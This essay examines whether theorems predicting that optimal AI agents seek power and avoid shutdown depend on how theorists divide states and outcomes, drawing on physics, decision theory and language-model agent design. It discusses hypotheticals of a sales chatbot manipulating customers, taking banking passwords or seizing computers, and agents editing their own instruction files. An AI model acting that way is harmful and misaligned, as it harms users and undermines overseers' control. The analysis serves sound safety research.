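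The most detailed description possible therefore leaves every agent without any options. To get 1,024 futures for the free agent, we had to describe the laboratory down to its atoms while leaving open what the agent's own atoms would do. The claim that almost every action leads to its own set of futures when states are described exactly relies on this same combination, which may be sensible but doesn't follow from physics.

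Several philosophers and physicists locate the possibility of choice in this gap between coarse and exact descriptions. The philosopher List (2014), in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise*, argues that even if each state of the world allows only one future, the more coarsely defined state of an agent and its environment can be consistent with several. The physicist Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, says that calling something an agent means ignoring some of the physical links leading to what it does. When a gas heats up under compression, either a person pushing a piston or a wind driving air down a mountainside can be the agent, because describing the gas doesn't require knowing why the push happened.

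In Rovelli's model of choice, the macroscopic histories of the world coincide until the agent acts and differ afterwards. Many microscopic histories are compatible with each branch, so the branching doesn't conflict with determinism. Choosing among N alternatives creates log₂ N bits of information, so ten choices between two actions would create ten bits, and Rovelli argues that creating them requires a rise in entropy. An observer could read these bits from the macroscopic world, so the entropy requirement applies to visible differences between futures, not to the number of microstates. Rovelli adds that quantum randomness changes nothing essential. It replaces a single future with a set of probabilities, but it doesn't give the agent a way to select among them.

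If options depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment, moving the line will change the count. For the boxed agent, we drew the line around the program, so the small parts in the box belonged to the environment and could take 1,024 arrangements. If we instead draw it around the box and treat everything inside as the agent's body, nothing outside the line depends on what the agent does. The agent's count then falls from 1,024 to 1, even though the physical system is unchanged and we describe the environment as exactly as before.

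*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) offers some help with where to draw the line. It argues that causal relations are irrelevant in a closed system but not in an open subsystem, and that good physical arguments can define the boundary of such a subsystem. One of its conditions for a causal agent is a supply of low-entropy energy that keeps the agent away from equilibrium. This condition would exclude the destroyed machine, but it doesn't determine whether a battery in the box belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses that agents that are part of the world they reason about have no crisp boundary with their environment.

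### Irreversibility and macrostates

Arguments about keeping options open rely on steps that an agent can't undo. Shutdown matters in Turner's models because it is a terminal state. But at the level of microstates, an agent can't enter a terminal state if the laws are reversible. A terminal state leads to itself under every action. If an action also led into it from another state, that action would send two different states to the same state, so it would not be reversible. The ring therefore has no terminal states.

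Yet machines do break, and they don't reassemble themselves. Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, explains how this can happen under reversible laws. The microstate of a gas in a box consists of the position and momentum of every particle. To define a macrostate, we can divide the box into small cells and give the number of particles, the momentum and the energy in each cell, within some tolerance. Infinitely many microstates fit any such description, and macrostates differ enormously in size. For N particles, the macrostate with the gas spread evenly through the box is about 2ᴺ times as large as the one with all the gas in the left half, and N is at least 10²⁰ for an everyday amount of matter.

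If someone removes a partition and lets the gas spread, almost every microstate in the small region moves into the much larger one. The microscopic laws allow the gas to return, and it would retrace its path into the left half of the box if we could reverse every particle's velocity at once. But the microstates that lead back there are a tiny fraction of the larger macrostate, and nobody can pick them out. We call the spreading irreversible because the gas will practically never leave the larger macrostate. Even so, the microstate still determines, in principle, where each particle came from.

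The same is true of a fire that destroys two different books. The two outcomes look alike to anyone examining the ash, but the exact positions of the atoms in the smoke still differ depending on what was printed on the pages. A switched-off or shattered machine is also a macrostate, and its microstate keeps changing forever. Rovelli argues more generally about time that without macrostates we can't even say that agents affect the future and not the past. Anyone who calls death irreversible has therefore already grouped microstates together.

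This grouping also makes it easy to overcount the outcomes of destruction, because a burned machine and its smoke have far more possible microstates than the working machine. The agent can't choose among these microstates. Starting from an exact microstate, a given sequence of actions leads to one arrangement of the smoke, and the agent doesn't know which. To the agent, that arrangement is as random as the direction in which the wrapper lands. Counting every microstate as an outcome would wrongly make destruction appear to offer by far the widest choice.

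### Counting in a continuum

The numbers above are finite because the agents chose between two actions at each of ten steps. Starting from one exact state, finitely many sequences of actions reach only finitely many states, even if space is continuous. But a real agent can turn a wheel through any angle or push with any force within some range, so even short plans lead to infinitely many states.

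The agent might have to choose between two dials, one 10 centimetres around and the other 20, and then leave the pointer of the chosen dial at any point on its rim. Each dial has infinitely many positions, so n/(m + n) becomes infinity divided by infinity. Pairing the positions doesn't settle the ratio, because the result depends on how we pair them. If we match each point on the small dial with the point at the same angle on the large one, each dial contains a copy of the other's positions. But if we match points at equal distances along the rim, the small dial covers half of the large one, which then seems to have twice as many positions. The set of positions is the same either way, so the theorist has to choose a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets. Measuring by angle makes the dials equal, while measuring by length makes the large one twice the size of the small one.

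Drawing rewards independently doesn't work here either. If each of infinitely many positions gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, both dials will have positions with rewards arbitrarily close to 1, so neither has a higher upper limit, and there may be no best position. Turner acknowledged that several key results break down for infinite sets, and suggested that finite sets may be enough because a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes. *Prediction and Empowerment* also assumes finitely many states, partly to avoid mathematical trouble with deterministic rules on continuous spaces and partly to count information in bits. In both cases, someone has divided the continuum into cells before the counting begins.

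Physicists have a standard measure for microstates. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* notes that the partition into macrostates depends on what is specified as macroscopic. It compares the sizes of macrostates by Liouville volume, which is ordinary volume in the space of all positions and momenta. This volume is used because the laws of motion preserve it. A set of microstates may change shape over time, but its volume stays the same. According to *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior*, without this property the connection between volume and probability would be impossible or at least very problematic. Quantum mechanics allows something closer to a count, because Lebowitz measures the size of a quantum macrostate by the number of dimensions of a space of wave functions. But the wave functions in that space still form a continuum, and statements about "most" of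 them again rely on a chosen measure.

Measuring reachable outcomes by Liouville volume still wouldn't support the argument that agents prefer freedom to a box. Suppose we know the initial microstate of the laboratory only to within some small region of volume v. Each of the 1,024 sequences of actions carries that region to another of the same volume. If none of the resulting regions overlap, the free agent can reach a total volume of 1,024v. The same calculation gives 1,024v for the boxed agent and v for the destroyed one.

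## Does the design of the agent settle what the states are?

Exact physics gives no useful count of an agent's options, but an engineer who builds an agent has to decide what information it receives and what it can do. Turner argued in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021) that these decisions, together with how the environment responds, fix the set of states. If so, a theorist isn't free to split or merge states. Turner had earlier accepted that the power-seeking theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, and wrote the essay to retract that view.

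Training produces a policy, which takes in an observation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Before training, someone has to choose how to encode the observations and actions. The observations might be camera images or Pac-Man screens, and the actions might be the numbers 1 to 10, which go to a robot's motors or to the computer running the game. Turner calls these two encodings the interface between agent and environment. If what the agent observes next also depends only on its current observation and latest action, then each possible observation is a state and the environment determines how the agent moves between them, so the theorist doesn't have to choose what the states are.

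Turner applies this to an extreme form of the objection, in which Pac-Man's "game over" is really 5 googolplex different states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner agrees that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once. But the claim is about the encoding, so we can check it without playing the game, and Turner calls it "both falsifiable and false". A screen of 200 by 300 pixels in 16 colours can show about 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, far fewer than a googolplex, and a reward function on screens can't distinguish deaths that look identical on the screen.

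This reply puts two situations in the same cell exactly when the agent receives the same input in both. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) gives a general mathematical description in which an agent can distinguish only some of the events that an outside observer can, so the agent's partition is coarser than the observer's.

The reply also works for the candy wrapper. If the agent's camera is too blurred to show which way the wrapper points, the candy is one state and waiting is optimal with probability 3/4. If the camera can resolve a million directions, the probability that waiting is optimal falls to about three in a million. So the two theorists who seemed to disagree are each right about a different agent. The same applies to Filan's two versions of Pac-Man, which differ in whether the last screen shows the final board.

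Still, as with any finer description, the better camera changes the count only by adding goals that depend on wrappers. Turner accepts this, writing that the encodings "determine which reward functions we can express" and that the theory should reflect that. The count then depends on the agent's design, but it covers the goals that the design allows, including many that no designer would want.

### Who chooses the interface?

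In the comments on the essay, Adam Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but not his argument. Shimi objected that the world largely determines the MDP only once someone has chosen the interface, and that this choice is still open. He suggested a Pac-Man with only three states: the start, the red ghost, and "live happily ever after". Turning left then leads to one ending and turning right to the other. Each turn is optimal with probability 1/2, so optimal policies no longer tend to keep Pac-Man alive.

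This interface would be hopeless for playing the game. An agent that receives the same signal everywhere in the maze has to follow the same rule at every junction, and a ghost will soon catch it. The three states also fail Turner's condition, because whether the agent stays alive depends on its position, which they leave out. They would be enough only if the actions were equally coarse, for example if "right" handed control to a separate program that could play well forever. Someone could build such an agent, and Shimi's count would be correct for it.

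Shimi expected practical pressures to narrow the choice. Designers want simple models, which favours fewer states and actions, but they also want good performance, which requires enough states to capture subtle cases. Shimi thought the need for performance ruled out the three-state Pac-Man and the need for simplicity ruled out Ofer's action log. There might be no perfect balance, but the acceptable models would mostly be similar, and their differences probably wouldn't affect power-seeking.

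Turner replied that the theory doesn't need a single correct architecture, because the question is what will happen with the agents people build. We can take the environment as given, consider the encodings that designers might supply, estimate which goals they would give each kind of agent, and apply the theorems. Anyone who proposes a different MDP must either dispute how the environment works or predict that designers will supply another encoding. Turner thought it plausible that the encoding would make little practical difference, but did not claim that it would.

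In the candy example, a forecaster might give a 70 per cent chance that the agent has the blurred camera and a 30 per cent chance that it has the one that resolves a million directions. If rewards are IID in both cases, waiting is optimal with probability 0.7 × 3/4, or about 52 per cent. This figure depends on a prediction about cameras, which evidence can correct, and not on how the forecaster describes candy. Until that evidence comes in, the figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 75 per cent.

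Shimi also worried that we might have to watch optimal agents to find out which states they have, which would make the theory useless for avoiding dangerous ones. Turner answered that the encodings and the environment's dynamics are enough to identify the states without running the agent. That is convincing for Pac-Man, where the program's code contains all the dynamics, but nobody has such code for an agent that acts in the world at large.

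### The salesperson chatbot

Ofer's sales chatbot may keep sending messages after the customer has closed the browser window. Ofer meant it as a case where the choice of state decides whether any tendency exists. Suppose the bot sends three messages, choosing each from the same list of ten, and the customer's replies depend only on what the bot has written. If the state is all the text so far, each opening message can lead to 10 × 10 = 100 complete transcripts, so no opening is better for more goals than any other.

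The count changes if one of the ten messages is an insult that makes the customer leave and the exchange stops there. Opening with the insult leads to one transcript. Any other opening can still lead to 91, because one second message ends the exchange and each of the other nine allows ten third messages. About 99 per cent of the versions of a typical goal now favour a given polite opening over the insult. But if the bot keeps writing after the customer leaves and the state includes those messages, each opening again leads to 100 transcripts and the tendency disappears.

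Ofer and Turner agreed that most goals favour nothing in particular when the transcript always continues. Ofer thought that a sufficiently capable bot might still manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner objected that Ofer had switched models. No agent is more capable than an optimal policy, and the text-only model has no resources to gain, because resources neither appear in the state nor affect what happens next. A model that included them would have different states and dynamics, and the theorems might give a different answer.

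A coarse model of the physical world might record only whether the bot has the customer's banking password and which of five accounts the customer's money ends up in. Without the password, the money stays where it is, which is one outcome. With it, the bot can leave the money in any of the five accounts. If the rewards for these six outcomes are IID, getting the password is optimal with probability 5/6. The model doesn't record the conversation, so polite and rude ways of getting the password count as the same.

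A physical model doesn't always have this effect. Ofer then imagined a state that lists the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, where the bot's messages appear by "magic" at each step. Turner answered that nothing on such a planet could take away the bot's ability to produce messages. If each sequence of messages also leads to its own state, the model has the same structure as one in which an agent writes a string in slot 1, then another in slot 2, and so on. The theorems treat models with the same structure alike, so if most goals favoured taking over the planet, most goals would also have to favour writing certain strings in the slots, which Turner considered absurd. Replacing a text model with a physical one therefore helps only if the new model merges some of the histories that the text model kept separate, or if events in it can stop the agent from producing messages.

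By this point the two were discussing different questions. Ofer was considering a single goal, the amount of money the customer pays. If some message would lead the customer to start a program that seizes most of the world's computers and directs payments to the company, an optimal policy for that goal will send it, or something at least as profitable. Turner replied that a similar statement is true of any message, and that convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner is right about what "convergence" means, but the symmetry of the text model is no reason to think that a bot trained to bring in money would be safe. Turner also said that the result shows nothing about the risks from learned optimizers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own.

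The money goal also raises a problem for the reply that the agent's design settles what the states are. A customer can type "I've paid" without paying, so two exchanges can have the same text but bring in different amounts. The interface fixes a set of states based on the text, but the company can't define its own goal, a reward for actual payments, in terms of them.

### Agents that read their own output

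A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Researchers who train such models by reinforcement learning commonly treat all the text so far as the state. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a state contains the standing instructions, the user's request and every token the model has produced. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses the same kind of state. So every state includes a complete log of the model's actions within the response. Shimi expected the desire for simplicity to rule out such a log, but a language model needs it to perform well, because the model can't sensibly continue a sentence without the beginning of it.

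The end marker does create a tendency not to stop at once. Suppose the vocabulary has two words and the marker, and a response can have at most three tokens. Stopping at once gives one finished text. Starting with either word leaves seven possible texts, one if the second token is the marker and six if it is another word. If rewards for finished texts are IID, there is therefore a 7/8 probability that starting with a given word is better than stopping at once. With a realistic vocabulary and length, that probability is practically 1. The tendency only reflects how many texts are longer than the empty one, so it would be strange to see a will to survive in it, even though it formally resembles avoiding shutdown.

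*CPGD* (2025) describes a second widely used model, which treats the whole response as a single action, so the state is just the user's prompt and the episode ends after one step. In the small example, the 15 possible responses become 15 separate actions. Each is equally likely to be best, and the language model never has a chance to keep its options open. Turner's criterion seems to favour the token-by-token version, because the network returns a probability for each possible next token. But *Hista and Numca* gives a reward only when the response is complete, so exactly the same responses can count as good in both versions.

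Language-model agents also use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes software, carries out a request. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which includes the model's earlier outputs. Even if the user changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex normally adds a message about the change and keeps the earlier text, so that the server can reuse computation it has already done. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) similarly lists tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning among the things that accumulate as an agent works.

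Codex's requests are stateless, meaning each one carries all the information the model needs. This suits Turner's account very well in one respect, because there is no doubt about what the policy receives. But the inputs then form a tree like the one in Ofer's blog example, where counting reachable outcomes shows no tendency to gain power.

The tree can't grow forever, because a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the input with a shorter list of items that represents it, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version in which Claude, the company's model, writes a summary and the software replaces the whole history with it, reducing nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 500,000 possible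 texts of 100,000 tokens, but only 10 to the power 10,000 of 2,000 tokens. Many possible histories must therefore share a summary, so branches of the tree can merge.

What the model writes in the summary partly determines which branches merge. Turner's reply assumes that a designer supplies the encoding and that we can then ask what an optimal agent would do with it. But here the agent's own behaviour helps determine which differences between its past actions remain in its input.

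Anthropic also offers a method that deletes old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude. By default, it starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses intact, and removes the results of earlier ones but not the calls themselves. The customer's own software keeps the full history. If we take the policy's input as the state, we should use the edited history, but someone modelling the customer's software would have equally good reason to use the full one.

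### Inputs, internal representations and the world outside

The formal model in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes the states of the environment, the agent's observations and the agent's internal states. In Pac-Man, the environment's states and the agent's observations coincide if the screen shows everything that matters. With a language-model agent, all three can differ, and a theorist has to decide which of them to count.

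Input strings are the easiest to inspect, but they don't satisfy Turner's condition. Two copies of Codex could have identical prompts and ask to read the same file, but what they observed next would depend on the contents of each computer's disk. Anthropic's *Memory tool* makes the difference larger. It lets Claude write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later, and its instructions warn that the context window "might be reset at any moment". In Anthropic's example, Claude looks up saved guidelines before working on a customer service ticket. If two companies sent the same prompt but had different guidelines on file, Claude would see different text after the same action.

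Theorists usually handle such cases with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which has hidden states that determine what the agent observes. Turner remarked in parentheses that the argument about interfaces should also hold for POMDPs. The interface fixes the possible observations and actions, but not the hidden states. If the candy wrapper lies behind the camera, a model with one hidden candy state and a model with a million predict the same observations. The camera's design gives no reason to prefer either model, so a theorist who counts hidden states can still get almost any answer.

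Counting observation histories would avoid this, because the interface fixes them. But a language-model agent's observations include its own actions as long as nothing removes them. Under the conditions of Turner's result about action-observation histories, equally many goals then favour each action. On Turner's reply, therefore, these agents can tend to seek power only if the count is not definite. A tendency to avoid being cut off can still appear, as with the customer who leaves, but only in a model where the history actually ends.

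The people who use these agents mostly care about the world outside the agent. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and its final message is only a report that the work is done. Describing states at the level of files would be sensible for such a goal, but a theorist who does so is relying on what the user wants.

The interface is also not clearly separate from the world outside it. Codex takes some of its instructions from files, and outside servers can change the tools they offer it mid-conversation. An agent with permission to edit those files could change the instructions it later receives. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), who study agents that must predict one another, point out that standard reinforcement learning theory treats policies as separate from the world they inhabit. Turner's essay makes this simplification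 deliberately, setting aside hardware failures as not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. The simplification is harmless for Pac-Man, but if an agent can access the machine it runs on, a theory of shutdown has to cover interference with that machine.

The remaining candidate is the model's internal representation. A network might represent two differently worded requests the same way, and its grouping of inputs would then be a partition that no theorist had imposed. *General agents need world models* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It proves that if an agent performs well enough on a large set of simple goals, an algorithm can recover an approximation of the environment's transition rule from the agent's policy. However, the proof applies to fully observed Markov environments. The algorithm recovers the probabilities of moving between states that the researchers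 have already specified, so we can't use it to discover which states to specify.

In practice, the engineers who maintain these agents treat state as whatever the agent needs to continue its task. OpenAI's guide to compaction describes it as reducing context size while "preserving state needed for subsequent turns". Anthropic's default summary instructions tell Claude to record the user's request, the work completed, important discoveries and the next steps. What must be kept therefore depends on the task. For example, an agent can forget the order in which it opened files if it is fixing a bug, but not if it is investigating who opened them and when.

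## Do the agent's goals settle which differences between outcomes count?

A theorist could decide what counts as a separate outcome the way an engineer decides what an agent must remember, by asking what the task requires. On this proposal, two outcomes are different only if they can differ in value under some goal being discussed. If no such goal depends on which way a candy wrapper points, a million wrapper directions count as one outcome, and waiting is optimal with probability 3/4 no matter how sharp the agent's camera is. The same rule would merge the states in Thorstad's Dreamland if counting sheep and counting goats had the same value under every such goal.

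The rule is easy to apply to one goal. A system whose goal depends only on the number of paperclips needs one cell for each number. Turner's three imagined systems maximise paperclips, the blueness of a pixel and the number of people who look happy. If each quantity has ten levels, a partition for any one of these goals has ten cells, but a partition for all three needs 1,000, one for each combination. Rearranging rewards among those 1,000 cells produces goals that nobody had in mind, such as a preference for exactly four paperclips, the seventh level of blueness and two people who look happy. So even when the goals determine the cells, we still have to decide which goals over those cells to count.

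### Maurice and the emptiness problem

Decision theorists have argued about a similar rule because they need to know when someone's preferences are inconsistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

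Maurice can defend himself by splitting staying at home into two outcomes. He enjoys staying at home when the alternative is Rome, but staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain makes him look like a coward. He can then rank the four outcomes without a circle, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

But anyone with circular preferences can use this defence. If every difference between outcomes may count, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. Broome called this the emptiness problem and suggested two remedies. The principle of individuation treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The requirement of indifference lets us split outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must value them equally unless some difference between them justifies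 a preference.

For the candy wrapper, both remedies give a probability of 1/4 that the best outcome is on the candy side. The principle of individuation merges the million directions into one state with one random reward, while the requirement of indifference keeps a million states and gives them all the same reward.

But both remedies need a standard of what it is rational to want. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that followers of David Hume can't accept one. Hume saw nothing irrational in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds only that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. But consistency rules out nothing if outcomes can be split at will, so Broome concluded that a Humean must accept any pattern of choices. Arguments for convergent instrumental goals are Humean too, because they are supposed to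 cover even a system that wants only paperclips.

Mamou thinks that a moderate Humean can avoid the problem. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything the agent cares about, so it can't be used to check whether the description is right. That requires a separate theory of how agents represent their options. On this view, Maurice has four outcomes if he cares about looking like a coward and three if he doesn't, and we can count them without judging what he ought to care about.

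We would still have to find out what Maurice cares about, and his choices alone don't reveal it. The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking him to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome, two options he could never actually choose between. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves Rome, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices make sense if we split Rome into two outcomes, depending on whether she could have stayed at home, and Dreier's question about staying at home doesn't reveal this. Someone who watched an AI system make these three choices also couldn't tell which outcomes it distinguished.

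Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat redescribing outcomes as a strategy for defending the axioms against counterexamples. In response, Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. A theorist of convergence can similarly leave the states as fine as they are and restrict which goals may be assigned to them.

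### Goals over whole histories

If goals are unrestricted, the rule merges no outcomes. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that every policy perfectly maximises some goal. The goal can simply give the agent 1 at each step if it does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that twitches at random therefore maximises some goal perfectly. Shah later found essentially the same argument in Dreier's work on preference, and compared splitting outcomes finely with moving from preferences about snapshots of the world to preferences about its whole history.

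The construction needs a repair if an episode can end early. Suppose the policy twitches for two steps, switches the robot off at the third, and would twitch for the rest of a 50-step episode if the robot were still running. A robot that follows the policy earns 3. A robot that departs from it once, at the third step, and then twitches until the end earns 49. The goal that was supposed to rationalise switching off therefore rewards staying on more. To fix this, we have to give the robot nothing for any step after its first departure from the policy.

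Shah was criticising the idea that a very capable system must pursue goals in the dangerous sense because it will look like an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts describes the twitching agent more generously, as perhaps "a creature of more refined tastes, who cares about whole delicate histories". Whatever we call its preferences, any two different histories differ in value under some goal of this kind. If we allow all these goals, the outcomes are complete action-observation histories, for which Turner found no tendency towards power in deterministic environments.

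In the discussion of Shah's essay, one critic replied that training would eliminate these goals, because a learning system graded on later results does badly if it spends its time running in circles. Another participant pointed out that this adds a premise. The argument about convergence now requires that something about the way people build AI systems makes those systems care about outcomes. Shah did not object to such a premise and thought that people probably would build goal-directed systems. But the premise is an empirical claim about builders and does not follow from the definition of a goal.

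### The same goals in a finer model

Once we have settled on a distribution of goals, we can carry it over to a finer model without changing its verdict. Let f take each state s of the finer model to the coarse state that contains it. Each coarse reward function R then has a counterpart R′ that ignores the added detail:

R′(s) = R(f(s)).

If the added detail never affects how the agent can move between coarse states, the best it can do under R′ from s equals the best it can do under R from f(s). So if we draw R from any distribution and translate it into R′, each action is optimal with the same probability in both models, and POWER is also the same. In the candy example, we would draw one reward and give it to all million wrapper directions. Turner made the same point to Ofer about goals that ignore the action log.

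We can also translate in the other direction. Suppose one theorist's model has a million wrapper directions with independent rewards, and the agent can choose among them. Only the highest of these rewards matters to the agent. Another theorist can get the same result with a single candy state by drawing its reward from the distribution of the highest of a million draws, and giving chocolate, the hug and the nap one ordinary draw each. Taking the candy is then optimal with probability 0.999997, even though this model has only four terminal states.

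So the theorists who arrive at 1/4 and 0.999997 disagree about the agent's goals. One expects the agent to be indifferent to wrappers, and the other expects it to care about them as much as about anything else. Each could express this view in the other's model. The number of states matters only because theorists use it to choose a distribution, by giving every state an independent draw from the same distribution.

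The permutation argument faces the same difficulty. Turner extended it in 2022 to restricted sets of plausible goals. The extended result applies if, whenever a swap turns a plausible goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set, the new goal is also plausible. Suppose the plausible goals are those that ignore wrappers. Swapping the rewards of chocolate and candy with a north-pointing wrapper usually gives a goal that treats north differently from every other direction, so the new goal isn't plausible. The result therefore doesn't apply in the finer model, although the same goals favour waiting by three to one in the coarser one.

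### Goals with short descriptions

Ofer suggested weighting each reward function by how likely we are to encounter an AI system that pursues it, and thought this should favour goals with short descriptions, making it a simplicity prior. Turner agreed that POWER can be calculated with a simplicity prior, but doubted that it would do what Ofer wanted, because many goals that depend on an action log are also simple to specify. Ofer answered that these are very few compared with all the goals that depend on the log. Turner then pointed out that rewarding a particular sequence of actions is hard without a log, and challenged Ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man that depends only on the game's state and makes a patient optimal player begin by circling the maze anticlockwise. Such functions exist, but they seem harder to specify.

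Suppose a simplicity prior gives each goal in the candy example a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits, and that we consider only goals of getting exactly one thing. Suppose also that "candy", "chocolate", "a hug" and "a nap" each take 10 bits to describe, and that there are 2²⁰ (about a million) wrapper directions, each of which takes another 20 bits to specify. "Candy with the wrapper pointing this way" then has about a millionth of the weight of plain "candy", so all 2²⁰ of these goals together weigh as much as plain "candy". The candy side therefore has two shares of the weight and the other side has three, so taking the candy is optimal with probability 2/5. Using 2²⁰⁰ directions wouldn't change this, because each would take 200 bits to specify.

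This is much more stable than giving every state an independent draw, which made the probability of taking the candy almost 1. But it depends on the language in which we describe goals, so a theorist who uses a simplicity prior has to defend a choice of language instead of a choice of partition. In a language designed to describe wrapper positions briefly, each goal of the form "candy with the wrapper pointing this way" might take 21 bits in total instead of 30. Those goals would then have 512 shares between them, and taking the candy would be optimal with probability 513/516, or more than 99 per cent.

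The relevant notion of simplicity might be how easily a training process produces a goal. The commenter ricraz objected to Turner that the goals agents might learn are very different from the space of reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning rules about how to act and bad at learning to plan for outcomes, in which case training on almost any reward function would produce agents without convergent instrumental goals. Turner accepted that the biases of the training process are important. We can investigate those biases by experimenting on neural networks, but we couldn't use such experiments to determine whether a wrapper direction is really a separate state.

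### Goals about features

Mamou discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that the properties of people's options drive their preferences. For example, John might want to see a film tonight because he enjoys films, but also not want to because it would disappoint his mother. Turner's 2022 work on features applies a similar idea to reward functions. A feature is a property of states that a goal is allowed to depend on, and designers normally reward features. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a football-playing AI gets them for touchdowns. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody could choose a separate reward for each one.

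In Turner's example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid and goes either left, where it can end in one of two terminal states, or right, where it can end in one of three. If each state can have its own reward, the proved version of the permutation result guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of the ways to assign a goal's rewards to the states, because the three states on the right have room for only one non-overlapping copy of the two on the left. (Turner's conjectured bound would give 3/5.) Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape drawn on the agent's square, with only a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right. A goal then consists of three numbers, one for each shape. If they are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and in four the 3 goes to the circle or the star, so the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

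Merging states has strengthened the tendency here, but it can also weaken it. In Turner's example, the goal can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead. The possible versions of that goal split evenly between favouring survival and favouring death, even if giving each state its own reward would have favoured survival by 1,000 to one.

Counting by other features of the same grid could reverse the result. Suppose the two terminal squares on the left are red and blue, and the three on the right are all green. If goals can depend only on colour, going left is optimal for two thirds of the versions. A designer who rewards shapes and one who rewards colours will build different agents, and each count is correct for the corresponding agent. But someone who doesn't yet know what designers will reward can't say which way these agents will tend to go.

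### When features respect the environment's symmetries

Turner also asked when a tendency that holds for states must hold for features too. The permutation theorems rely on swapping states, such as a triangle square on the left and a star square on the right. The tendency carries over to features if swapping states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. In this example, we can exchange the squares and then look at their shapes, or look at the shapes and then exchange the words "triangle" and "star", and the result is the same. We can then swap the weights a goal gives to features, just as we swap the rewards of states in the permutation theorems.

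The condition fails in another of Turner's grids, where the features are the agent's coordinates. The agent starts at (0, 0) and can go left to a terminal state at (−1, −1) or right to one at (1, 1). The map is symmetrical, so with a separate reward for each state, neither side has an advantage. Suppose instead that the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. With weights of −2 and −1, the left end has a reward of 3 and the right end −3, so the agent goes left. Swapping the weights changes neither total. With two positive weights, the agent goes right in both versions. Exchanging the two coordinates cannot turn (−1, −1) into (1, 1), so the two versions of a goal always agree, and which side they favour depends entirely on the goal we started with.

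We could restore the balance by also counting versions in which both weights change sign, so that half the versions would favour each side. But this would assume that a designer is as likely to penalise a quantity as to reward it, which is often false.

Turner's discussion of the strategy game StarCraft II shows how much depends on such judgements. Suppose that an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If at least one weight is positive, successful training teaches the agent to gather a positively weighted resource, however we rearrange the weights. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, even if that means losing. If they are all zero, it learns nothing. Turner concluded that agents will seek power in this setting if designers use positive weights. That conclusion is reasonable, but it no longer relies on counting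 outcomes. Anyone who assumes that goals favor having more resources has already assumed most of what a theory of convergence was supposed to explain.

### Near-duplicates

An agent can care slightly about wrapper directions. Merging all the directions ignores this preference, while giving each an independent value exaggerates it. We can represent a weak preference by correlating the values of similar outcomes.

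Suppose that every outcome's value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The values of any two wrapper directions have a correlation of 0.99, while chocolate, the hug and the nap have values independent of these and of each other. Each wrapper direction's value is then the sum of a part shared by all the directions, which accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and a private part with a standard deviation of only 0.1. An agent that takes the candy gets the shared part plus the highest of k private parts. That highest private part averages at most

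0.1 × √(2 ln k).

This grows extremely slowly because of the square root and the logarithm. A million directions add about 0.49 standard deviations to the value of the candy, and 10¹⁰⁰ directions add about 2.1.

The private parts might also be bounded. If they are uniform between −0.17 and 0.17, for example, the correlation is almost the same, but the best direction is worth at most 0.17 more than the shared part, however many directions there are. The table shows the probability that taking the candy is optimal in each case.

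| Wrapper directions | Independent values | Correlation 0.99, normal private parts | Correlation 0.99, bounded private parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 39% | 30% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | practically 100% | 85% | 30% |

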